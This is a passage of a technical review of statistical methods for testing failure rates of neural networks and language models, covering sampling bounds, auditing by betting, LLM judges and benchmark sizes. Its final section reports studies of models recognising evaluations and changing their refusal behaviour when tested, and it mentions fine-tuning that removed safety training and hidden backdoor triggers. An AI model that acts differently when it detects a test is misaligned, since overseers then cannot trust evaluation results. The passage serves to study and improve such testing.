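One round of splitting with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 changes to each takes 10 million model evaluations, whatever the failure rate. At those settings, splitting needs fewer evaluations than a clean-sheet test only for failure rates somewhere below 1 in 10 million. Smaller settings might be enough, since reducing the number of inputs to 1,000 made no visible difference in the collision experiments.

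Splitting gives no finite-sample guarantee when it passes a model. The estimate is unbiased only if step 4 spreads the copies perfectly, and in practice they remain correlated with the few survivors they came from. If the failing inputs form an isolated pocket surrounded by low scores, every copy may move towards some other region and miss the pocket. The stopping rule doesn't help, because it ensures only that the *estimate* is below the minimum, not that the true rate is. But when the method does find a failure, it returns the failing input, which proves that the property can be violated. The tester must also be able to choose inputs and see scores, so the method can't be used with an interface that returns only labels.

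### Fitting a curve to the scores

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often random changes to an image make a network's confidence in a wrong label exceed a limit, such as 60%. The method changes the image at random, typically 1,000 times, and each time records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and takes the share of the curve above the limit as the failure rate. For one image, the scores had a mean of about 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A limit of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that mean, which implies a failure rate of about 4%.

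The scores often don't follow a bell curve. Only 1,282 of 10,000 test images gave scores that passed the Anderson–Darling test, a standard check of fit. For the others, Levy and Katz apply a *Box–Cox transformation*, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make their distribution more symmetrical, and then repeat the test. If the scores still fail, the method gives no result. It succeeded in 82% of attempts in one experiment and 90% in another.

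The check of fit can't guarantee a sound result, although they argue that it does, because it can reject a bell curve but never establish one. A sample of 1,000 scores also contains almost no information about events rarer than 1 in 1,000. Suppose that most scores lie around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but 1 disturbance in 2,000 produces a wrong label with confidence 0.9. A sample of 1,000 misses all such disturbances 61% of the time. The fitted curve then puts the limit of 0.6 six standard deviations above the mean and gives a failure rate of about 1 in a billion, when the true rate is 500,000 times higher. By counting failures in the same sample instead, the tester could validly conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but any stronger conclusion depends entirely on the curve.

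*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact count on six small networks and found differences of at most one percentage point. However, these networks' failure rates ranged from 10.6% to 95%, and simply counting failures on 10,000 random inputs would have been about as accurate. On ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the exact count didn't finish within 24 hours.

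*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) estimated failure rates for the same networks and property from a million plain random draws each, which allows a comparison with RoMA. For the five networks that both papers list, the rates differ by at most 0.14 percentage points, for example 0.82% from RoMA against 0.75% from plain sampling. RoMA's curve therefore fits well enough at rates of 1% to 3%. Plain sampling took about half a second per network and RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes, though on different machines. None of these checks covers the much rarer failures that RoMA is meant to measure.

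In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using RoMA to certify a car's emergency braking system, and accept that it has two weaknesses. RoMA can't issue a valid certificate if the scores don't fit the distribution it assumes, and it may certify an unsafe system if the sample misses a narrow region of failures.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA by averaging its results over 100 images to score a whole category, such as ships. The ten categories scored between 99.52% and 99.91%. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that a score is off by more than five percentage points, and reports a bound below 0.16% for every category. But the inequality requires the full range of possible values, and the paper instead uses five standard deviations on either side of the mean. With the true range, from 0 to 1, the bound is 2 · exp(−0.5), or 1.21,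 which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 1,060 images per category, and the five-point margin would still be more than ten times the difference between the best and worst categories.

### Methods that keep a guarantee

SAVER, a toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, assumes no particular shape for the distribution of scores. It asks whether a network's output falls within an allowed set with at least a required probability, and offers two rules for the number of samples. The *DKW inequality* bounds the error in the whole distribution of scores at once and takes ln(2/β)/(2ε²) samples, where ε is the tolerated error and β the chance of exceeding it. The *scenario* rule passes the network if every sample falls inside the set. With β = 0.001, the three examples needed these numbers of samples:

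| Task | Requirement | DKW | Scenario | Exact clean sheet | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with extreme random inputs | 99.9% of outputs within a set radius | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | 6,905 | yes |
| Digit classifier, noisy copies of a 7 | 99% correct | 38,005 | 1,251 | 688 | no |
| Aircraft steered by camera | 90% of runs end within 1 m of the centre line | 381 | 126 | 66 | no |

The fifth column comes from the formula for a test that allows no failures, which applies here because the scenario rule uses only the worst sample. The formula gives the same guarantee with about half as many samples.

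The third task is a simulation of a light aircraft taxiing 100 metres. A network estimates the aircraft's position from noisy camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to steer. The 381 runs took two hours, so the sample size matters. Under the scenario rule, as in any clean-sheet test, only a pass would have had a guarantee. A controller that ended within 1 metre in 95% of runs, better than required, would still have a 99.8% chance of at least one bad run among 126.

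When a network fails, SAVER calculates how far the tester must widen the allowed set. The scenario rule widened the aircraft's band from 1 metre to 2.25 metres, which contains at least 90% of future runs with 99.9% confidence. The DKW rule gave a narrower band of 1.9 metres, but Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues set its tolerated error to 10%, equal to the allowed failure rate. This band contains 90% of the simulated runs, so the guarantee covers only 80% of future runs.

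Marzari and colleagues' algorithm, ε-ProVe, maps where a network is safe. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box-shaped region and labels the box safe if all of them are safe, or unsafe if all fail. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and tests each part. The sample size comes from a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits. If more than 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the probability of drawing 3,500 safe inputs would be at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, about 2.4 in 100 million. Marzari and colleagues conclude that, with 99.9% confidence, every box labelled safe is at least 99.5% safe.

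The proof counts only the boxes that end up with a label. The algorithm could wrongly accept a bad box each time it tests one, so the count should include every box tested. Counted this way, the 99.9% figure holds for up to about 41,000 tests. The experiments allowed up to 18 successive splits, which could in principle produce several times that many tests.

For one small network, an exact count found unsafe inputs in only 2 of the 252 boxes labelled safe, and less than 0.05% of each of those 2 boxes was unsafe. Across the small networks, the ACAS Xu networks and a set of robot-navigation controllers with 22 inputs, the total area labelled safe was on average 1.27% smaller than the safe area found by exact count or estimated from a large plain sample. The ACAS Xu runs took under half a minute each, and the slowest navigation run took about 75 seconds.

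Plain sampling is still the better choice for testing whether a failure rate exceeds a threshold. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe used at least 8.6 million queries to label 2,462 boxes safe. The boxes cover 97.47% of the input region, and up to 0.5% of each may be unsafe, so the overall failure rate is at most about 3%. A million plain samples gave an estimated failure rate of 0.75%, with an upper bound of about 0.78% at the same confidence. With its extra queries, ε-ProVe also locates the safe regions, which a developer can use to decide where a network needs retraining.

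## Experiments on language models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester can measure either the failure rate on one prompt or the average failure rate over the input distribution. The average is 10% both for a model that gives a bad answer to every prompt 10% of the time and for a model that always fails on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest.

When a test estimates the average failure rate across prompts, ten answers to each of 100 prompts do not count as 1,000 independent queries. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the nine extra answers per prompt add no information, and the tester has only 100 results. Longjohn and colleagues avoided this problem in their Bayesian study by estimating a separate rate for each prompt.

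A program can check whether an image classifier's prediction has changed, but an expert may have to read a language model's free-text answer to score it. Most of the experiments below therefore count *labels*, meaning outputs that someone has scored.

### Bounds for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues computed exact binomial bounds at 95% confidence for four harmful requests, one to Microsoft's Phi-4 and three to Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Each run had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (word pieces). Sampling found no harmful answer at any temperature, so every lower bound was zero. The upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4% and reflect the budget more than the models. A thousand tokens are enough for about 12 answers from Phi-4, and 12 harmless answers can't rule out a harmful-answer rate of 26%.

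Their own method raises the lower bound by searching the tree of possible answers. The search starts from an empty answer and treats each possible next token as a branch. Multiplying the model's token probabilities along a path gives the probability of that partial answer. When the judge flags a partial answer, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The total covers only the branches explored so far, so unlike a binomial bound, it is certain not to exceed the true rate p.

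To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues average the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search expands partial answers that are probable and close to that direction. A poor direction slows the search but can't make the total too high.

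| Model and request | Upper bound from sampling | Highest lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 25–28% | 3 in 100 trillion |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 4–5% | 6 in 10 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B, breaking into Wi-Fi | 9% | 4 in 100 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 9–12% | 1.3 in a million |

If the lower bound is above the threshold θ, the test can fail the model with no chance of error. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, however, all four requests remain undecided because the threshold lies between the two bounds. The search is useful for refuting a claim that harmful output is impossible. At a rate of 6 in 10 million, plain sampling would take about 1.7 million answers on average to produce one example.

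The guarantee depends on Nazeri and colleagues' assumption that once the judge marks a partial answer harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. A list of forbidden words, which served as the judge for at least three of the requests, meets this condition. A judge that reads the whole answer might rate it harmless despite a harmful beginning, and the total could then exceed the true rate. The printed pseudocode also omits the step that removes a finished branch from the list of branches, and without that step the search could count the same branch twice.

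The search needs the activations and the probability of each next token, so it treats only the judge as a black box, not the model. The activations only guide the search, so a tester with token probabilities alone could run a cruder version with the same guarantee. A customer who receives only text can't run either version. The judge must also make 5,000 to 10,000 decisions, compared with fewer than 100 for plain sampling, because half the budget goes to expanding branches and each expansion produces 10 or 20 partial answers to score. That many decisions is practical for a word list but not for human judges.

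### Searching for a weak spot

An average rate can hide a group of inputs on which the model does badly. Auditors often look for such groups by choosing each test case in light of earlier results and stopping when they are convinced. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what this practice can prove. They define a *failure mode* as a group that makes up at least a set share of inputs, 5% in their experiments, and has a failure rate above the threshold. Two opposed hypotheses follow:

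- the *model's hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists;
- the *auditor's hypothesis* is that, by query m at the latest, the auditor's strategy will settle on failure modes and sample only from them.

The model fails if its hypothesis is refuted and passes if the auditor's hypothesis is refuted. The auditor bets against the two hypotheses in separate games, and the wealth in each game is an e-process, so the auditor can stop at any time. Suppose the threshold is a 15% failure rate and the auditor bets on a rate of 30%. Each failure then doubles the auditor's wealth, and each success multiplies it by 0.82. If the model's hypothesis is true, this bet doesn't gain on average in any large enough group, so the auditor can switch groups on a hunch without weakening the guarantee. At an error limit of 5%, the model fails when wealth in this game reaches 20.

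Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that before query m, the chance of a pass can't exceed the error limit, however good the model is. Suppose one auditor finds nothing wrong, and a second samples the same groups up to query m − 1 and only failure modes from then on. The auditor's hypothesis is true for the second auditor, so a pass must have probability at most 5%. Both auditors see the same kind of results before query m, so the limit applies to the first one too.

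The procedure starts the second game at query m. With m = 40 and a threshold of 15%, a model can't pass before query 58 even if every query is a success, because each success multiplies wealth by at most 1/0.85. Practitioners often use only 10 to 50 test cases, which may be enough to fail a model but not to pass it.

A pass is also weak evidence if the auditor searched badly. It rejects the claim that the auditor had settled on failure modes by query m. With a bad search, both hypotheses can be false, and a pass then counts as correct even though the model has a failure mode. The 5% limit therefore applies to failing a good model but not to passing a bad one. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that this gap closes as m grows if the auditor's strategy always eventually settles on a failure mode when one exists. Some learning algorithms have this property in the long run, but the auditor still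 doesn't know how large m must be.

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. No language model answered them. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues simulated right and wrong answers, with high failure rates in chemistry, and set the threshold at 15%. They ran each setting 100 times with at most 250 labels per run:

| Setting | Failure rate in chemistry |
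|---|---|
| Large weakness | 60–75% |
| Medium weakness | 25–50% |
| Small weakness | 23–40% |
| No weakness | 4–8% |

The adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after every label to predict failures from a question's wording, then sampled where it predicted the most failures. The most powerful version also set its stakes based on the results and reserved part of its wealth for later starting points, which limited the effect of early losses. Auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance found the weakness less often and frequently passed models that had one. No method reported a weakness when there was none, but the methods that were better at finding weaknesses needed more labels to reach a pass.

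An auditor who already knew the weak spot could fail the model after as few as 15 to 25 labels. So few labels are enough only when the weakness is severe. With ideal stakes, the test needs an average of about 4 labels for a group that fails 70% of the time, 9 for one that fails 50% of the time, and 42 for one that fails 30% of the time. The weak spot, chemistry, was also easy to sample because it supplies 42% of the questions, so the experiment gives little evidence about groups near the 5% minimum.

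The second experiment tested a real language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline disagreed with the experts in 12% of comparisons overall, and in 0% to 42% depending on the category. Eleven categories exceeded the 17% threshold. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories' error rates, but it came to sample the worst ones most. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. Only an auditor that was told which categories were weak needed fewer labels.

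The definition of a failure mode is stricter than these examples suggest, because it allows any set of inputs, however arbitrary. The pipeline's wrong outputs make up 12% of the comparisons, so they alone form a group with a 100% failure rate. More generally, if a model always fails on more than 0.75% of inputs, some group containing 5% of inputs fails more than 15% of the time. The model's hypothesis is therefore false for many good models, and the audit really measures whether the auditor can find the failures from features of the input.

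### Comparing groups of people

Fairness audits test a difference between two rates, such as the gap between men's and women's approval rates for a loan. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) take one decision from each group at a time and multiply a hypothetical bettor's wealth by 1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁), where Y₀ and Y₁ are the two decisions and λ is the stake. If the groups have equal average outcomes, the bettor's expected wealth doesn't change, whatever the stake. The audit can fail a model but can't pass one, because wealth that stays low doesn't prove that the gap is zero.

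Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which check whether shuffling the group labels would produce an equally large gap. The models included random forests and logistic regression, and made predictions from tables of credit, census and insurance data. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without a correction raised the false-fail rate far above its limit. With a correction, the permutation test was valid but slower than betting. The guarantee for betting also held when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

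They add a final random draw for audits that run out of budget. The auditor may fail the model with probability equal to the final wealth times the error limit. For example, with a final wealth of 10 and an error limit of 5%, that probability is one half. The auditor can draw only once and can't collect more data afterwards.

To allow for a tolerance, Chugg and colleagues split the wealth between two betting games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtract the tolerance from the difference in each. The expected number of queries is roughly proportional to 1/(gap − tolerance)². For a gap of 3 percentage points, raising the tolerance from 0 to 2 points multiplies the expected number of queries by about nine.

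However, the printed rule for this version is wrong because it allows negative stakes. For a perfectly fair model, the difference minus the tolerance is negative on average, so a negative stake makes money. If the betting rule adapts to past results, it will move to a negative stake, and the test will eventually fail the fair model. Restricting both games to stakes of zero or more fixes the test. The published comparison used no tolerance, so the error doesn't affect it.

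Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, ask whether seeing more than the final decision speeds up an audit. They tested small neural networks that predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, with a tolerance of 5 points for the gap between men and women. One measure was the gap in how often the network predicts a high income. The other was the same gap among people who do have a high income. Their auditor saw decisions, probability scores or *logits*, which are the raw values behind the scores. The table shows average queries over 20 runs for the larger network, with an asterisk where the audit usually ended without a verdict:

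| Data and people covered | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California, everyone | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, high earners | 7.5 points | 2,751* | 2,757* | 2,512* |
| California, high earners | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329* |

Using logits reduced the number of queries by about 60–70% in the first two rows and by little or nothing in the other two. A gap in average logits is also a different quantity from a gap in decisions, so a faster audit that uses logits may test a different property.

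For high earners in the Adult data, the sequential audit of decisions reached the right verdict in 20% of runs, compared with 100% for a fixed-sample test that used all 3,362 available people. This comparison is unfair to sequential testing because Pitsiorlas and colleagues define the right verdict by the gap among those same 3,362 people, so the fixed-sample test can't be wrong. A sequential audit that ended undecided had also queried everyone, so the auditor could have calculated the gap directly.

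The stopping bounds have no proven error rate. Pitsiorlas and colleagues take them from Wald's sequential test, but Wald's proof doesn't apply because their ratio compares the best-fitting unfair rates with the best-fitting fair ones, both chosen after seeing the data. One fair network failed the test in 2 of 20 runs (10%), above the nominal limit of 5%, but 20 runs are too few to show that the true error rate exceeds that limit.

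### Detecting a change after an update

A provider may alter a model after an auditor has approved it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to the approved model and the current one and score both answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier results to give higher values to the old model's scores than to the new model's. Each pair of scores, b from the old model and b′ from the new one, then multiplies wealth by

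(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerated change. They measure change by the largest average difference that any network of the chosen type could find between the two sets of scores. If the change is at most ε, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε. This is never more than exp(ε), so wealth doesn't grow on average.

Richter and colleagues further trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each model during the process. With the tolerance set to zero and at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change in even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. Versions that had changed more took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 4%, within the 5% limit.

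Choosing the tolerance, ε, is harder because it isn't a rate users would recognise. Richter and colleagues calibrate ε against changes they consider harmless. Running Llama 3 with different sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038. With that as the tolerance, the test detected a change in toxicity in all five versions they trained on unrelated tasks. For translation, they compared Llama 3 with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, and set ε at 0.0072, the estimated effect of adding examples to the prompt. The test detected a difference after 100 prompts in nearly all of the 32 runs.

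Aya was the better translator, which shows that an alarm means the model changed, not necessarily that it got worse. A tester who only wants to know whether failures have become more frequent should use a one-sided test. The test also can't conclude that a model is unchanged, and Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as *backdoors*, which affect the output only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

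### Cheaper labels

A second language model can judge every output cheaply, but it makes mistakes. A tester can treat its scores as predictions and use a few human labels to correct them. Each labelled output gives the estimate

Z = μ + (Y − m) / r

where μ is the judge's average prediction over all outputs, Y is the human label, m is the judge's prediction for that output, and r is how often the tester picks that output relative to picking at random. On average, Z equals the true rate however bad the judge is, provided that every output has some chance of selection. The tester can therefore bet on Z as on any other result. A bad judge then costs extra labels but doesn't invalidate the verdict.

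Suppose the true rate is 10% and the judge is wrong on 2% of outputs, with as many false positives as false negatives. With random selection, the variance of Z is about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for a human label alone. Near the threshold, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the variance, so the tester needs between a fifth and a quarter as many human labels as it would without the judge.

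For rare properties, the same correction can increase the variance. At a true rate of 0.1%, with a judge that is wrong on 1% of outputs, the variance rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. Giving the judge less weight avoids this increase, and Park and colleagues (2025) average over several weights in a threshold test for a single model. But in Case B, no weighting lets a model pass with few human labels, because people still have to rule out harm among the outputs that the judge marks as harmless. If these are nearly all the outputs, that takes nearly as many clean labels as the 4,185 of the clean-sheet test, unless the tester trusts the judge.

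Zhou, Xie and Liu use corrected estimates to decide whether an update has improved a model's accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by no more than a tolerance. Their method, SOLD, also uses the judge to choose which prompts people label. *Neyman allocation*, the standard choice for a fixed budget, minimises the variance of the estimate by concentrating on prompts where the judge is unsure, but it can be a poor choice for betting. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a prompt correctly. Its prediction is then close to +1, but the human label could still be −1, two points lower. If the tester picks that prompt a tenth as often as under uniform random sampling, such a label would lower the estimate by 20. The tester must keep every stake small enough to withstand that drop, even if it never happens.

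SOLD therefore gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection in proportion to how far its label could fall below the prediction. The next table shows average labels relative to SOLD, without adjusting the judge's probabilities along the way:

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Random prompts, with judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half random, with judge | 1.64 | 1.82 |
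| Random prompts, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation, with judge | 6.49 | 9.47 |

MMLU-Pro is a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The updates were Llama 2 from 7B to 13B, Llama 3 to 3.1 at two sizes, and Mistral 7B from version 0.1 to 0.2, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Most of the saving in labels comes from correcting the judge's predictions, since random selection already needs far fewer labels with the judge than without it. Choosing prompts well saves roughly another quarter.

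On EVOUNA, a collection of human-marked answers from question-answering systems, random labelling without a judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD. The model updates tested on EVOUNA included GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT and ChatGPT to GPT-4, and the judge combined Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs on the two collections.

The saving on MMLU-Pro depends on a judge much stronger than the models under test. Zhou, Xie and Liu cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a correction of this kind, with items chosen for labeling at random, saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. A developer testing its best model usually has no stronger judge. In simulations with a severely overconfident judge, SOLD also needed almost twice as many labels as a version that adjusted the judge's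 probabilities to the labels collected so far.

Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' results, instead of a judge, to predict which benchmark questions a new model will get right. They then choose the questions that should narrow a confidence sequence for its accuracy fastest. Random selection sometimes did better, which they attribute partly to wrong predictions and partly to the limit on stakes that also hampers Neyman allocation. The largest safe stake against an accuracy of 50% is 0.67 when the tester picks every question equally often, but it falls to 0.01 if the tester picks even one question a hundredth as often. Random selection is therefore the safer default until a tester has checked the predictions on a model whose results are already available.

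## Published evaluations and certification cases: do the assumptions hold?

Published safety evaluations usually give a percentage. To treat that percentage as the result of a threshold test, a reader has to know how many prompts lie behind it and whether they meet the assumptions of the binomial formula. Kaur's review of July 2026 begins with the number of prompts. It covers eight widely used suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. For five of them, the table shows what a run without a single event would establish:

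| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean run (95%) | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

A model whose true rate of harmful answers is 0.1% would give none on AdvBench 59% of the time. None of the eight suites has enough prompts to rule out that rate, but seven have at least the 299 needed to rule out a rate of 1%.

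These figures describe the suites' designs, not any model's results. They also depend on the assumption that all the suites count the same thing, which Kaur admits is a simplification. XSTest measures how often models refuse harmless requests, whereas SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Companies often want to show that a new model is safer than the previous one. This comparison takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

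Kaur also reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Across the nine, only one harm measure came with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total, and no document described how far the results depended on each other. The missing totals matter because a reported rate of 1% could mean 1 event in 100 trials, which leaves true rates up to 4.7% plausible, or 100 in 10,000, which lowers that limit to about 1.2%. The review is preliminary and doesn't cover 2026 system cards.

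### Prompts from the same template

Benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates, each filled in many ways. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so 520 prompts carry less information than 520 independent draws. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always agree.

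With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent prompts. The upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur describes this as a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance and not the chance of a clean run. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each template its own rate drawn from a Beta distribution, puts the bound at about 1.2% for the same ρ. If all prompts from the same template gave the same result, there would be only 21 independent results, and the bound would be about 13%.

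A tester can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because ρ describes how failures cluster. The tester has to estimate it from other models that did fail, or assume a cautious value.

Templates don't affect a verdict about the benchmark if the tester draws prompts from it at random, but they matter when the tester generalizes to requests outside the benchmark.

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't say how many of those were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, an observed rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per answer. The rate per answer matters because users receive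 individual answers, but these figures can't be used to check it against a threshold of 0.5%.

### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. A true harm rate of 0.1% would then look like 1.09%, and more than nine in ten flagged answers would be harmless. If the true harm rate doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only to 1.18%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the distortion. If s is the flagged share, the true rate is

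p = (s − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

with TPR the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). It works well for common properties but is fragile for rare ones. If the judge in the example really flags 1.1% of harmless answers and the tester believes it is 1%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.21% instead of 0.1%.

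The tester therefore needs human labels to measure the judge's false-positive rate very precisely. By the formula of Feng and colleagues, a tester who allows a 5% chance of a false pass needs about 34,000 human-labelled harmless answers to give a perfect model a 50% chance of passing a 0.1% limit. This is true even if the judge scores an unlimited number of further answers. If people score every answer instead, a perfect model passes after 2,995 answers.

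Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. They compare using a fixed number of human labels to measure the judge's accuracy with using them to grade the model's answers directly. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than about 85% of the time to help when the true rate is 50%, and more than 99.9% of the time when the true rate is 0.1%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

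When harms are rare, the tester can collect harmful examples on purpose, because the correction stays valid even if the labelled sample contains far more harmful answers than the test does. However, the judge's error rates must be the same in both sets, and a judge that catches blatant examples may miss subtle ones.

Feng and colleagues lower the cut-off to allow for uncertainty about the judge, and state that this strictly controls false passes. Their theorem gives a weaker guarantee, because it adds a remainder of unstated size that shrinks as the samples grow. The remainder can be large. For example, suppose the limit is 10%, the judge never flags harmless answers but misses one harmful answer in ten on average, and humans have labelled 100 answers, of which ten are harmful. The judge has a 35% chance of catching all ten. If it does, the tester estimates that the judge misses nothing,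 and the formula includes no margin for error in that estimate. With 10,000 judged answers, a model exactly at the limit therefore passes about a third of the time, although the stated maximum rate of false passes is 5%.

Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by adding one success and one failure to each estimate, so that ten catches out of ten count as 11 out of 12. Feng and colleagues suggest exact Clopper–Pearson limits as a future improvement for rare failures. With these limits, ten catches out of ten, and the 5% split equally among the three estimates, a tester could claim only that the judge catches at least 66% of harmful answers. The cut-off would drop from about 10% to below 6.6%.

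The choice of judge can decide whether a model passes. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, replacing one judge with another raised the share of answers judged unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4% for the same Gemini model. With a threshold of 10%, the two judges would give opposite verdicts. They agreed 97.9% of the time on whether the model had refused, so the study made refusal its main measure. However, an answer that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful.

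### Test prompts and real requests

A verdict also depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The supplier has promised 90% accuracy in Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Accuracy on the German mix is 90.7%, so the second tester would wrongly fail the system. Both testers could have corrected their results by weighting cats and dogs by their frequencies in Germany.

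No such simple list of categories exists for language models. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the user queries (0.057 and 0.055). It is unsurprising that benchmarks of harmful requests differ from user queries in this way. Kaur points out that the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

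Finding no failures on test prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions. The model might fail only on inputs that are common in deployment but almost absent from the test, such as Srivastava's hidden triggers.

One possible linking assumption is that no input is more than R times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most R times the rate in the test. With R = 10, AdvBench's bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%, and showing that the rate in use is below 0.1% takes about 30,000 clean prompts. A value for R is hard to justify. Small differences in wording can matter. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor format changes switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

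### Models that recognise a test

Even with the right mix of inputs, a test can give the wrong result if the model behaves differently when it detects the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use, and asked which came from evaluations. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

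These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not what it notices unprompted or acts on. According to UK AI Security Institute figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A tester who searches the model's answers for such remarks could therefore conclude that evaluation awareness is falling when it is rising.

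The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Several experiments found an effect:

- In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured influence of their own values on their answers, in almost all the models tried.
- In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), refusal rates on 52 prompts from the FORTRESS safety benchmark were 21.9 percentage points lower when the framing suggested a test of capability than when it suggested a test of safety. Much of the effect came from a minority of prompts. Without the 21 most influential ones, the difference was 4.6 points.

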